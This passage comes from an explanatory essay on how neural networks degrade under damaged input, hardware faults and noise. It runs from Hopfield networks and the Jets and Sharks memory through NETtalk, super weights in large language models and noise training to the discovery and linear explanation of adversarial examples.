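The network ends in the mirror image of A, with every value reversed. A memory's mirror image is always as stable as the memory, because reversing all the units leaves every product sᵢsⱼ unchanged. The final energy is the same as after the successful repair of A, so one cannot tell from the final state or its energy that the probe was meaningless.

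The result also depends on the order of updating. If unit 3 updated first and the others followed in order, the same probe would end in B. If all eight units updated together, every unit would change sign at every step, and the network would alternate between the probe and its mirror image. When units update one at a time, this network can stop only in A, B or their mirror images, so all 256 possible probes end in one of those four states.

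The network compares patterns position by position, so a small displacement can be a very large error. Moving B one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, reverses all eight values. Hopfield wrote that in visual applications an earlier stage should already have extracted the image's features. Convolutional networks tolerate displacement through a mechanism that the Hopfield network lacks.

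### Hopfield's simulations

Hopfield measured error correction in a network of 30 units that stored five random memories. He started it from randomly altered copies of the memories and recorded how often it reached the memory nearest to the starting state. When the starting state differed from that memory in at most five units, the network reached it more than 90% of the time. The success rate fell smoothly as the difference grew, to 20% at 12 units. Chance would give about 10%, because the five memories and their mirror images make ten possible end states.

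This is good evidence of graceful degradation for corrupted copies of known patterns. The figure for 12 units is harder to interpret as a measure of damage. Two unrelated patterns of 30 units differ in about 15 places, so a state 12 units from its nearest stored pattern barely resembles any of the stored patterns.

A second test used random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in one of the ten assigned states, or memories. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% stopped very close to a memory. The network was 20 times as likely to reach some of the ten memories as others. In the 85% of runs that ended in an assigned state, the network turned a meaningless input into a perfect copy of a memory. That figure is not a success rate for pattern completion, because the starting states were not damaged versions of anything.

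The meaningless end states are a side effect of the storage rule. Dehghani describes one common type, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored memories. In a large network with random memories, this mixture agrees with each of the three at about 75% of the units. It has higher energy than a true memory but can still be a local minimum, in which case a probe that starts nearby will end there.

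Hopfield also tested memories that resemble each other. In a network of 100 units, two random memories differ in about 50. He stored eight memories and made one unusually similar to another. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, their minima were usually distinct but had moved away from the intended patterns, and when they differed in 10, the minima often merged. Handwritten 3s and 8s share many pixels, so raw images of digits are likely to be harder to store than the random patterns used in most of these simulations.

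### How many memories fit

Crosstalk grows with the number of memories. Hopfield found that a network could hold about 0.15 memories per unit before errors became severe. With 100 units and five memories, the memories were almost always exactly stable. With 15 memories, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up far from where they started. These runs started from uncorrupted memories, so the limit of 0.15 applies to keeping intact patterns stable, which is less demanding than repairing damaged ones.

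The physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later derived a limit of about 0.138 memories per unit for very large networks and random patterns. Recall breaks down at that load even though a simple estimate of the crosstalk implies that only about 0.4% of the units in a stored pattern would be unstable. According to Dehghani, the estimate leaves out feedback, in which the first few wrong units increase the noise on all the others and so produce more errors. A network that handles damaged probes gracefully can therefore fail suddenly when it stores too many memories. Hopfield warned that overloading makes every memory irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget. One remedy he tried was to cap the size of the weights, so that new memories gradually overwrite old ones.

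The figure of 0.138 allows a small proportion of wrong units in the recalled pattern. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) gives stricter limits for exact recall. A network of n units can store up to n/(2 log n) memories if most must be exactly recoverable, and up to n/(4 log n) if all must be. For 1,000 units, the three limits are roughly 138, 72 and 36 memories. A network with one unit for each pixel of a 16 by 16 digit could store about 35 random images under the loosest limit, whereas the zip-code reader learned from thousands of digits.

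A simple answer to Feynman's question about what other techniques would do the same job is a program that applies the nearest-neighbour method to the stored patterns. By definition, this always finds the nearest memory and never produces a mixture. Hopfield's network found the nearest memory a little over 90% of the time with moderate damage. Lippmann described a network that uses the nearest-neighbour method, the Hamming net, which needs 1,100 connections for 100 inputs and ten stored patterns, compared with almost 10,000 for a Hopfield network. Hopfield's design was attractive mainly because error correction emerged from many simple units without any central search, which made it interesting as a model of the brain and for building into chips.

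### The familiarity threshold

Hopfield recognised the problem with unfamiliar probes, writing that with a threshold of zero "the system behaves as a forced categorizer". Trained classifiers make the same forced choice. His remedy relied on the original network's units having the values 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. A unit at 0 adds nothing to the other units' totals, so when all the units are at 0, every total is zero, no unit switches on and the state is stable.

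At a threshold of zero, the network very rarely reaches this all-zero state. Raising the threshold, so that a unit needs a larger total to switch on, makes the network likely to end up there. According to Hopfield, it then does so from any starting state that does not resemble a memory closely enough, which amounts to "positive recognition that the starting state is not familiar".

The eight-unit network shows how this works when its weights stay the same, A is written as (11110000), and the threshold is raised to 1. If the probe is A with its first unit off, (01110000), the total for unit 1 is 2, so it switches on and A is restored. In the strange probe, now written as (11001100), units 1 and 2 each have a total of −2 and switch off. Units 5 and 6 then have totals of 0, which is below the threshold, so they switch off too. The remaining units stay off, and the network ends at (00000000).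 With a threshold of zero, the same probe would again have ended in the mirror image of A.

The higher threshold also makes the network worse at correcting some errors. If the probe is A with its fifth unit wrongly on (11111000), a threshold of zero recovers A. A threshold of 1 leaves only units 1 and 3 on, which is neither a memory nor the signal for an unfamiliar input. The threshold must therefore balance repairing damaged patterns against rejecting strange ones. Hopfield described the effect but gave no figures for how often a raised threshold caught unfamiliar probes or failed on familiar ones.

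He found another sign of familiarity in a network too overloaded for recall, with 100 units and 500 memories, none of which was stable. Units changed their values faster at the start of a run if the starting state was unfamiliar, and this difference separated familiar from unfamiliar states most of the time. Some other device would have to measure the rate of change, because the final state does not record it. This network could therefore be used to detect novelty even though it could not complete patterns.

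### The Jets and the Sharks

The gang memory that McClelland and colleagues used to explain graceful degradation works differently. It first appeared in McClelland's *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics* (1981). The network holds records of 27 fictional men, 15 Jets and 12 Sharks. Each man has his own unit, with two-way excitatory connections to units for his name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. Units for incompatible properties, such as "single" and "married", inhibit each other, as do the units for the 27 men.

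A user queries the network by activating any one or more property units. Activating "Shark" and "20s" excites the units of every Shark and every man in his twenties. Only Ken is both, so his unit becomes the most active and suppresses the others. It then activates the units for his name and his remaining properties.

Whether an error in a query is harmless depends on its size and on which other records exist. Ken is the only burglar among the Sharks in their 20s. The query "Ken, Shark, 20s, bookie" gets his occupation wrong, but it still matches him on three properties and nobody else on more than two. Without the name, the query "Shark, 20s, bookie" matches Ken and six other men on two properties each. A mistake about the gang is worse, because "Jet, 20s, burglar" describes Lance, John, Jim and George perfectly. McClelland and colleagues excluded this kind of error, which points to the wrong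 memory.

The network can also fill gaps in its own records. McClelland deleted the connection between Lance and "burglar" and then queried the network with Lance's name. Lance's known properties partly activated the units for similar men, including John, Jim and George, who are all burglars. Together, these units activated "burglar" as Lance's occupation. The guess was right, but McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that it didn't have to be.

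The activation levels do not distinguish guesses from stored facts. In that run, the guess "burglar" reached 0.64, while "married", which was stored for Lance, reached only 0.55. "Divorced" rose to 0.35 because Jim and George are divorced. When McClelland strengthened the inhibition between the men's units from 0.03 to 0.05, Lance's unit kept the other men's units inactive. This removed the false marital status but also the correct guess about his occupation, since the same setting controlled both.

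A query about someone who is not in the records has no correct answer. For example, no Jet in his forties is a burglar, but eight men match two of those three properties, and the network has no unit to indicate that nobody matches all three. Weak activation spread over many names might serve as a warning, but the legitimate query "Jet" produces the same pattern. It also produces a description of the typical Jet as single, in his twenties and educated to junior high school level, although no individual Jet has all three properties.

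McClelland and colleagues also describe a model of reading that completes words. If a blot hides part of the last letter of WORK, so that it could be an R or a K, the letters W, O and R activate the unit for "work", which in turn strengthens K. The model can also complete letter strings outside its vocabulary. If the second letter of YEAD is partly hidden and could be an E or an F, the model selects E because of words such as YEAR, BEAD and HEAD. The same mechanism would push the model towards the wrong letter if someone had written YFAD, perhaps as a product code.

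All these networks improve a damaged input by moving it towards a stored pattern. This is the right correction if the input began as one of those patterns, but the networks apply it to every input. When the input is unfamiliar, the correction removes the features that distinguish it from the stored patterns.

### What modern Hopfield networks changed

In the classical network, the energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so the other memories have too much influence. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, proposed a steeper energy function. The overlap between a state and a memory is the number of units that agree minus the number that differ. Apart from constants, the classical energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power, n.

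A probe with 100 units, 10 of them wrong, has an overlap of 80 with the right memory and typically one of around 10 in size with an unrelated memory. If the energy uses squared overlaps, the right memory counts 64 times as much as an unrelated one. With fourth powers it counts 4,096 times as much, so it takes many more unrelated memories to outweigh it. When the energy uses nth powers, the number of memories that N units can store grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹, compared with N for squares.

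Krotov and Hopfield used exclusive-or as a small test to compare squares and cubes in the energy function. They stored the four lines of its truth table as memories in a network of three units, two for the inputs and one for the answer. With squares, all eight possible states have the same energy, so the energy doesn't determine an answer, whereas with cubes the correct answer always has the lower energy. They also treated digit recognition as pattern completion, with the image as the known part of a pattern and its label as the missing part. On a standard set of 10,000 test digits, their version with cubes, which learned its memories by backpropagation, had an error rate below 1.6%, slightly better than the best comparable networks.

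Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential function and proved that the number of memories can then grow exponentially with the number of units. They also calculated how this number depends on how much damage the network has to repair. Their formula holds for very large networks, but applied to 100 units as a rough illustration, it gives a limit of about 10¹⁵ memories if the probes contain no errors, about 100 million if 10% of the units are wrong, and about 700 if 25% are wrong. This capacity requires more storage, because the energy function compares the state with every memory separately, while the classical network combines all its memories in a single set of weights.

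In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues extended the exponential version to units with continuous values. The network measures the similarity between the probe and each stored pattern, converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the patterns. A single update retrieves a pattern almost exactly if it is much more similar to the probe than the rest are, but returns a blend if several patterns are about equally similar. They showed that this update is the same calculation as attention, which transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use to combine information from different parts of a text.

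Despite its greater capacity, the modern Hopfield network is still a forced categorizer. Its weights always add up to one, so it returns some combination of its stored patterns whatever the probe is. Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, showed that recall can even destroy the evidence that an input was unfamiliar. They used features from an image classifier as probes for such a network. At first, images from an unfamiliar collection had higher energy than familiar ones, but after four updates the two groups were almost impossible to tell apart.

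The solution proposed by Moriai and colleagues resembles Hopfield's all-zero state. They changed the energy function so that probes with too little similarity to the stored patterns move to a separate resting point at zero. Adjusting one constant changes the size of the region that leads to this point. They tested the method with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used images from nine other collections as the unfamiliar inputs. They set the cut-off so that 95% of the familiar images were accepted. With one of the classifiers, the method wrongly accepted 5.9% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 7.4% for the best earlier method based on Hopfield energy. When they trained a classifier on 100 classes instead of ten, this error rate rose to 35.3%, and the advantage over the earlier method almost disappeared.

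## Graceful degradation when the network itself is damaged

Hardware faults can change a network's weights or stop its units from working, even when the input is clean. Carter and colleagues objected to using "fault tolerance" to mean tolerance of noisy or incomplete input. They wanted to keep the term's usual meaning in computer engineering, which is a system's ability to keep working when parts of it fail. They also distinguished faults that occur after training from faults already present during training, because training may compensate for the latter.

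### Why spreading information should soften damage

In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing. For example, the network memory of the Jets and the Sharks has a separate unit for each man, so if Ken's unit fails, the network loses its record of Ken. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Losing one unit should make many patterns slightly less accurate instead of destroying one.

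Suppose an output unit switches on when its total exceeds 6, and 100 hidden units each contribute 0.1, which makes 10. Any 39 of the hidden units can fail and the total will still be 6.1. But if one hidden unit contributes 9 and the other 99 share the remaining 1, losing that one unit reduces the total to 1. The two networks give the same answer when undamaged. Tolerance of damage therefore depends on how evenly the contributions are spread, and having many units does not guarantee an even spread.

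The smooth curve that most units apply to their totals can also reduce the effect of damage, as Piuri (2001) explains in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*. The curve is nearly flat for large totals. With a common version of it, reducing a unit's total from 5 to 4 lowers its output only from 0.993 to 0.982, while reducing the total from 0 to -1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.27.

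### NETtalk

The best-known evidence for graceful degradation came from NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to convert English letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). The task is difficult because the same letter can have different sounds, like the "a" in "gave" and "have". Commercial systems of the time used pronunciation rules and a long table of common and irregular words.

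NETtalk received seven letters at a time and produced the phoneme for the middle one, using the three letters on each side as context. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units, and the network had 18,629 weights, including thresholds. Most output units stood for features of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Several of them together encoded each phoneme, and the program chose the phoneme whose code best matched the output. The text then moved along by one letter.

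The training text was a transcript of 1,024 words of informal speech by a first-grade child. After 50 passes through it, the network got 95% of the phonemes right. Without further training, it got 78% of the phonemes right in the next 439 words from the same child. If the errors were independent, the network would get every phoneme right in about 77% of five-phoneme words in the training text and 29% in the new text. The second test is evidence that the network can generalise to new text from the same speaker, but it has no bearing on how the network handles damage.

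To test how well a trained network tolerated damage, Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a different random number to each of its weights. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, although the average size of the weights was only 0.8. Larger changes reduced performance gradually. From this they estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of storage. They also damaged a network with changes of up to 1.2 and retrained it. Starting from the same level of performance, the damaged network improved much faster than it had during its original training.

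Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. The network's representation was distributed, with about 20% of the hidden units strongly active for any input. But small random changes to every weight are a mild form of damage because they partly cancel. If 16 of the 80 hidden units are fully active, random changes of up to 0.5 typically shift an output unit's total by about 1.2. If the changes all pushed in the same direction, the shift could reach 8. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave no figures for removing a whole unit or a large weight, which is a different kind of damage.

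### The argument from graceful degradation

Results like these became part of an argument for neural networks, particularly as models of the mind:

1. Networks degrade gracefully.
2. Symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols, do not.
3. Therefore networks are the better design.

Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, rejected the conclusion. He was writing for philosophers, and thought people who built networks usually knew the networks' limitations well. By graceful degradation he meant the ability to handle imperfect input, such as speech in a heavy accent, but he said very similar objections applied to claims about resistance to damage.

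One of Berkeley's objections is that the premise about symbolic programs describes only the programs of the day. Many of them failed on imperfect data, but that does not show that all symbolic programs must. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had made the same objection in 1990. Berkeley gave the example of truth maintenance systems, which can reason effectively from incomplete information. These programs record which conclusions depend on which assumptions, so they can withdraw a conclusion if an assumption behind it turns out to be false.

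This example rebuts only the claim about imperfect input, but conventional engineering also has a remedy for damage, which Segee (1992) describes in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*. Three or more identical subsystems perform the same calculation, and the system adopts the majority's answer. With five subsystems, any two can fail without affecting the result. A third failure can make the answer completely wrong, so this method provides fault tolerance without graceful degradation. Using five subsystems also takes five times as much hardware as using one.

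Berkeley's other objection is that one good property is not enough to show which design is better, even if only networks have it. He cited Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that networks have trouble with the structure of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbolic system, because such a system builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules.

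Someone could write a program that tolerates more damage than a network does. The best connectionist reply is to drop the claim of overall superiority and ask where the tolerance comes from. Programmers have to foresee a type of failure and add a mechanism to deal with it. In a network, the connections that do the ordinary processing would also provide the tolerance, as McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton argued for errors in a memory probe. If brains survive the loss of cells for the same reason, a network helps explain why they do, whereas a program with voting subsystems only imitates the result. This is a good reply, but it depends on networks being tolerant without special measures.

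### Does the tolerance come automatically?

In 1989, Carter and colleagues described many existing reports of fault tolerance as anecdotal. Their own network's sensitivity to damage varied from weight to weight. When they trained it to produce a sudden step from one value to another, losing a single large weight could move the step or create a second one. They pointed out that classification also involves such steps, so losing a weight could move a decision boundary.

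Segee called the belief that artificial networks are inherently fault tolerant "simply not true". He trained networks with 100 hidden units to reproduce a sine curve, which varies between −1 and 1. He then set each weight to zero in turn and measured the root-mean-square error, an average that counts large errors more heavily. Removing the most critical weight increased the error by between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on the training method. The damaged networks were therefore less accurate than a network that always output zero, which would have an error of about 0.71.

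The networks had plenty of units, but training had not spread the computation evenly among them. Segee explained that a few units may do most of the calculation, or two units may make large, opposite contributions that cancel out, so losing either one causes a large error. In another experiment, he gradually removed the 70 least relevant of the 100 hidden units during training. The smaller network was about as sensitive to the loss of a weight as the full one, which suggests the extra units had provided little protection.

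Reproducing a curve is a demanding test because any change in the output counts as an error. A classifier's answer changes only if the damage changes which output is highest. Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, used a pattern-recognition task and found some graceful degradation. Networks with hidden units were considerably more tolerant than a network without any, even when they had fewer weights. Emmerson and Damper had also expected tolerance to improve significantly with the number of hidden units, but it did not.

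Ordinary backpropagation reduces the error of the intact network and does not directly reward spreading the work evenly across it. Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993), in *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed that backpropagation does not make networks as robust to destroyed units as they could be, and proposed a modified version that makes them more robust. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, added random noise to the weights during training. In simulations of two classification problems, this improved fault tolerance and generalisation.

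Segee tried other researchers' method of switching off a few randomly chosen units at each training example so that the rest learn to compensate. Dropout, now a common way to improve generalisation, works similarly. When Segee switched off 20 of the 100 units at a time, the worst effect of losing one weight fell at least tenfold, but the intact network became less accurate. The method worked much better for radial basis function networks, whose hidden units each respond only to inputs within a small region. After this training, losing any one weight did these networks virtually no harm. Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, also found that tolerance depended on the training algorithm and the network's initial state.

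NETtalk's rapid relearning does not extend to every kind of damage. Its weights had been changed, but training could still adjust all of them. Training cannot repair a broken component, so the rest of the network has to compensate for it. Piuri retrained networks with such faults and found that this reduced the errors without eliminating them. Segee cited reports that retraining a damaged network sometimes took longer than starting again from new random weights.

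These findings weaken the connectionist reply to Berkeley. Engineers can make networks much more tolerant of damage, but they often have to train for it deliberately, just as programmers must add error recovery to their programs. The reply still has some force because such training produces a single network in which the same weights both perform the task and make the network tolerant of damage.

### Large language models

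Large language models have billions of weights, most of which tolerate some loss of precision. Engineers often store weights in 8 or even 4 bits instead of 16, much as Sejnowski and Rosenberg's estimate for NETtalk would suggest. Models also tolerate some pruning, or removal of weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. Beyond a certain threshold, performance collapsed. *Low-Rank Is Required for Pruning LLMs* (Zhang and Papyan) notes that pruning, unlike lowering precision, consistently makes models worse as the share of removed weights grows.

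Lowering precision changes each weight only slightly, and pruning usually removes the smallest weights because they are likely to matter least, so neither practice tests arbitrary damage.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single critical weight, which they call a super weight, could increase a language model's perplexity about a thousandfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. According to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of its research, Llama-7B can't produce meaningful text without its one super weight. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, makes the model only slightly worse.

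The super weight matters so much because it is usually in an early layer, where it produces an extremely large value that passes through the later layers almost unchanged. Without this value, the model becomes much more likely to choose very common words such as "the" over meaningful ones. The discovery is also useful in practice, because simple rounding of the other weights works well if engineers protect the few critical values.

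In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for critical units instead of critical weights. They ranked the units by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then switched them off in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In some models three units were enough, while one needed 28. The decline was often sudden. In a model with 70 billion weights, the probability of answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France was 74% with one critical unit off, 46% with two off and 0.0005% with three off.

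Subramanian and colleagues repeated the super-weight test on ten models. In five of them, they set to zero between one and six weights that the earlier research had identified, and perplexity rose enormously. Zeroing one weight reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80% to 26%, about the level of guessing. In OLMo-7B, accuracy on such questions fell only from 73% to 61%, although perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000.

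In the other five models, removing two weights had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion because they chose the weights by size alone, which is a poor guide to importance. Two of the unaffected models were the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Qin and colleagues made closely related versions of both collapse by switching off four units.

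All these experiments deliberately targeted the critical parts, which random faults would rarely hit. Qin and colleagues' largest model had 72 billion weights and more than 1.1 billion units, and losing just three of those units was enough to make it collapse. If 1,000 units failed at random, the chance of losing even one of those three would be about three in a million. Large models can therefore survive considerable random damage even though a few of their parts are essential, contrary to what Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded about NETtalk.

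## Random noise and deliberately chosen noise

A neural network tends to tolerate random noise in its input better than targeted noise, much as it tolerates random damage better than targeted damage. It may classify a digit correctly despite heavy random speckle, but misclassify it after a deliberately chosen change too faint for a person to notice. Both results follow largely from the way a unit adds up its inputs.

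### Why random noise averages out

For example, a unit might have 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Every input receives independent random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.1. The noise on one input typically changes the unit's total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. These changes mostly cancel, like the effects of dust specks on a scanned digit. Variance is the square of standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the total change has a variance of 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

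Someone who knows the weights can prevent the cancellation by raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowering the rest by 0.1. Each change then adds 0.001 to the total, which rises by 10. The change to each input is no larger than typical random noise, but the effect on the total is 100 times as great.

For n inputs with weights of size m and changes of size s, the typical effects on the total are:

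- random changes: √n × m × s
- chosen changes: n × m × s

The ratio between them is √n, so it grows with the detail of the input. It is 16 for a 256-pixel image of a digit and about 390 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph with three values per pixel. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is the sum of their sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never more than √n. It falls to nearly 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest, because only one input then has much effect on the unit.

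The cancellation also requires the noise on different inputs to be independent. If a scanner darkens every pixel by 0.1, and 6,000 of the weights are positive and 4,000 are negative, the total falls by 2, which is 20 times the typical effect of random noise. Blur and bad weather also change neighbouring pixels together, so the argument does not apply to them.

Averaging lets networks find faint patterns in noisy data. Suppose a class of images has a pattern that shifts each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, raising the total by 1. Random noise ten times as strong on each input moves the total by only about 0.1, so the unit can easily detect the pattern. The same sensitivity makes deliberately chosen noise effective, because anyone who can change each input by 0.02 can turn the pattern into its opposite.

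### Identifying aircraft from noisy radar

*Performance of Synthetic Neural Network Classification of Noisy Radar Signals* (Ahalt, Garber and colleagues, 1988) compared neural networks with older methods on a task where noise was the main difficulty. The classifiers had to distinguish five airliners, including the Boeing 747 and Concorde, from radar echoes at four frequencies. Each echo consisted of eight numbers, two per frequency, or four if the receiver measured only signal strength. The simulated noise was independent and Gaussian.

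Ahalt and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on clean echoes and on echoes with five levels of noise, ranging from about three times the power of the signal to one hundredth of it. The network's performance changed little until the training data reached the lowest of these noise levels. Changing the number of hidden units or layers also made little difference. A second network, which used competitive learning to match inputs to stored patterns, did worse as its training data became cleaner but performed similarly to the perceptron overall.

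These results mean that an engineer need not match the noise in the training data closely to the noise in use. However, two other methods were more accurate than both networks. The most accurate was a maximum-likelihood classifier, which calculates which aircraft would be most likely to produce a given echo. It requires full knowledge of the noise distribution, and it had an advantage because the simulation supplied that knowledge. The nearest-neighbour method, which needed no such knowledge, also beat both networks. Ahalt and colleagues nevertheless called the networks' performance "quite impressive" for such simple designs and expected better training methods to improve it.

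The task had only eight inputs, so averaging across them could reduce random noise by a factor of √8, which is less than 3. The study is good evidence against a general advantage for networks on noisy signals, but it has little bearing on images with thousands of pixels.

### Training with noise as a smoothness penalty

Developers can also add noise to the training data on purpose. They give the network a slightly different noisy copy of an example each time it comes up, which makes it harder for the network to fit individual examples exactly. Experiments around 1990 found that this could improve generalisation. Bishop (1995) explained why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*.

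Consider a network with one input x, one output y and a target t. Add a small amount of noise, e, to the input. The output then becomes approximately

y + e·y′ + ½e²·y″

where y′ is the slope of the output as the input changes, and y″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Training reduces the squared difference between output and target. Averaged over the noise, which has a mean of zero and a variance of η², the squared difference is approximately

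(y − t)² + η²(y′)² + η²(y − t)y″

The first term is the ordinary error without noise. The last term almost disappears at the end of training, because the best output for an input is the average of its targets, so the differences y − t average out to nearly zero. This leaves the middle term, a penalty on steep slopes that quadruples when the noise doubles. With many inputs, the penalty adds up the squared slopes for all of them. Training with noise therefore favours a smooth network, whose output changes gently with the input.

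The derivation ignores higher powers of e, so it holds only for small noise. It also assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to approach the best outputs. The penalty weights the slope at each input by how often the training distribution produces that input, so it does little to constrain the network's behaviour on inputs that are rare in that distribution.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, described the effect as blurring the function the network is supposed to learn. They pointed out that the method requires presenting the examples many more times to average over the noise. A developer can avoid these extra presentations by adding the penalty to the error directly. Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) compared four ways of keeping a network from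 becoming too complex, including training with noise, and recommended explicit penalties for most practical applications.

Smoothness of this kind gives much less protection against chosen noise. For a unit that just adds up its weighted inputs, each slope is a weight, so the penalty is η² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 both for the unit with 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and for a unit with a single weight of 1 and all the others at zero. The two units therefore have the same penalty, and random noise of 0.1 moves each total by about 0.1. But a chosen change of 0.1 to each input moves the total by 10 in the unit with many small weights and by only 0.1 in the other.

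### Wrong labels

Noise can also affect the labels instead of the inputs, so that a clean image has the wrong label. Suppose a clerk mislabels a random 10% of the sevens as ones. By Richard and Lippmann's result on class probabilities, the best outputs for a typical 7 are then 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "1", so the network still answers correctly. Random labelling errors do little harm as long as the right label remains the most common one for each kind of image. But if the clerk systematically labels every crossed seven as a 4, a network that learns its task perfectly will make the same error.

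Even random errors cause problems if the network can memorise individual examples instead of averaging over similar ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a large image classifier could fit the whole ImageNet training set with randomly shuffled labels. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the network's use of its connections differed between classes. The average separation between classes was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on shuffled labels and 0.365 after training on the correct ones. The network trained on shuffled labels had memorised its training set with almost as little separation between classes as an untrained network. Low training error is therefore no evidence that wrong labels have averaged out.

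### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give a particular wrong answer. They found hard-to-see changes that worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

Their experiments with handwritten digits allow a comparison between deliberately chosen changes and random noise. On a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made a network with two hidden layers misclassify every training digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same digits, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. With noise of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but about half of the answers were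 still correct. Tests with random noise alone would have suggested graceful degradation, meaning that errors increase gradually as the input gets worse.

The simple ratio roughly predicts these results. The images have 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so random noise should become comparably dangerous at about 28 × 0.058, or 1.6. The networks were somewhat more sensitive than that, probably in part because 0.058 is an average and some digits lie much closer to a decision boundary. Each digit also has nine wrong classes around it instead of one.

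Simple linear classifiers were about as vulnerable to chosen noise as neural networks with hidden layers, failing at a distortion level of 0.062. A strong penalty on large weights raised this level to 0.14 but also raised the error on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

Some alterations designed to fool one network also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit collection. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the digits altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the alterations to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.8% for random noise of that size. An attacker can therefore sometimes fool a network without knowing its weights.

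### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets of the input space, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. They started from the calculation above, which shows that a small change to each of n inputs can add up to an effect proportional to n. Designers choose units that respond linearly over much of their range because such networks are easier to train, so the effect carries over from single units to whole networks.

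If this is right, an attacker should be able to treat the network as linear, calculate once which direction of change in each pixel increases the error, and change every pixel in that direction by the same small amount. This avoids a long search for a rare pocket of misclassified inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using a change of 0.25 that left the digits easy for people to read. The error rate of a linear classifier that separated threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

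Goodfellow and colleagues then tested whether training with random noise protects a network. Networks trained with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the digits altered by the attack. They explained that random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so most noisy copies are no harder to classify than the original. Adversarial training, in which developers generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly, reduced the error rate on altered digits to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. But a network that resists this quick attack may still misclassify examples found by a more thorough search.

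### Networks with many layers

The linear argument is exact for one weighted sum, but the decision boundary of a deep network can bend. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the Euclidean distance from an input to the boundary in random directions with the shortest such distance. If the boundary is flat, random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to alter the answer, where d is the number of inputs. They proved that nearly the same ratio holds for any classifier whose boundaries curve gently enough.

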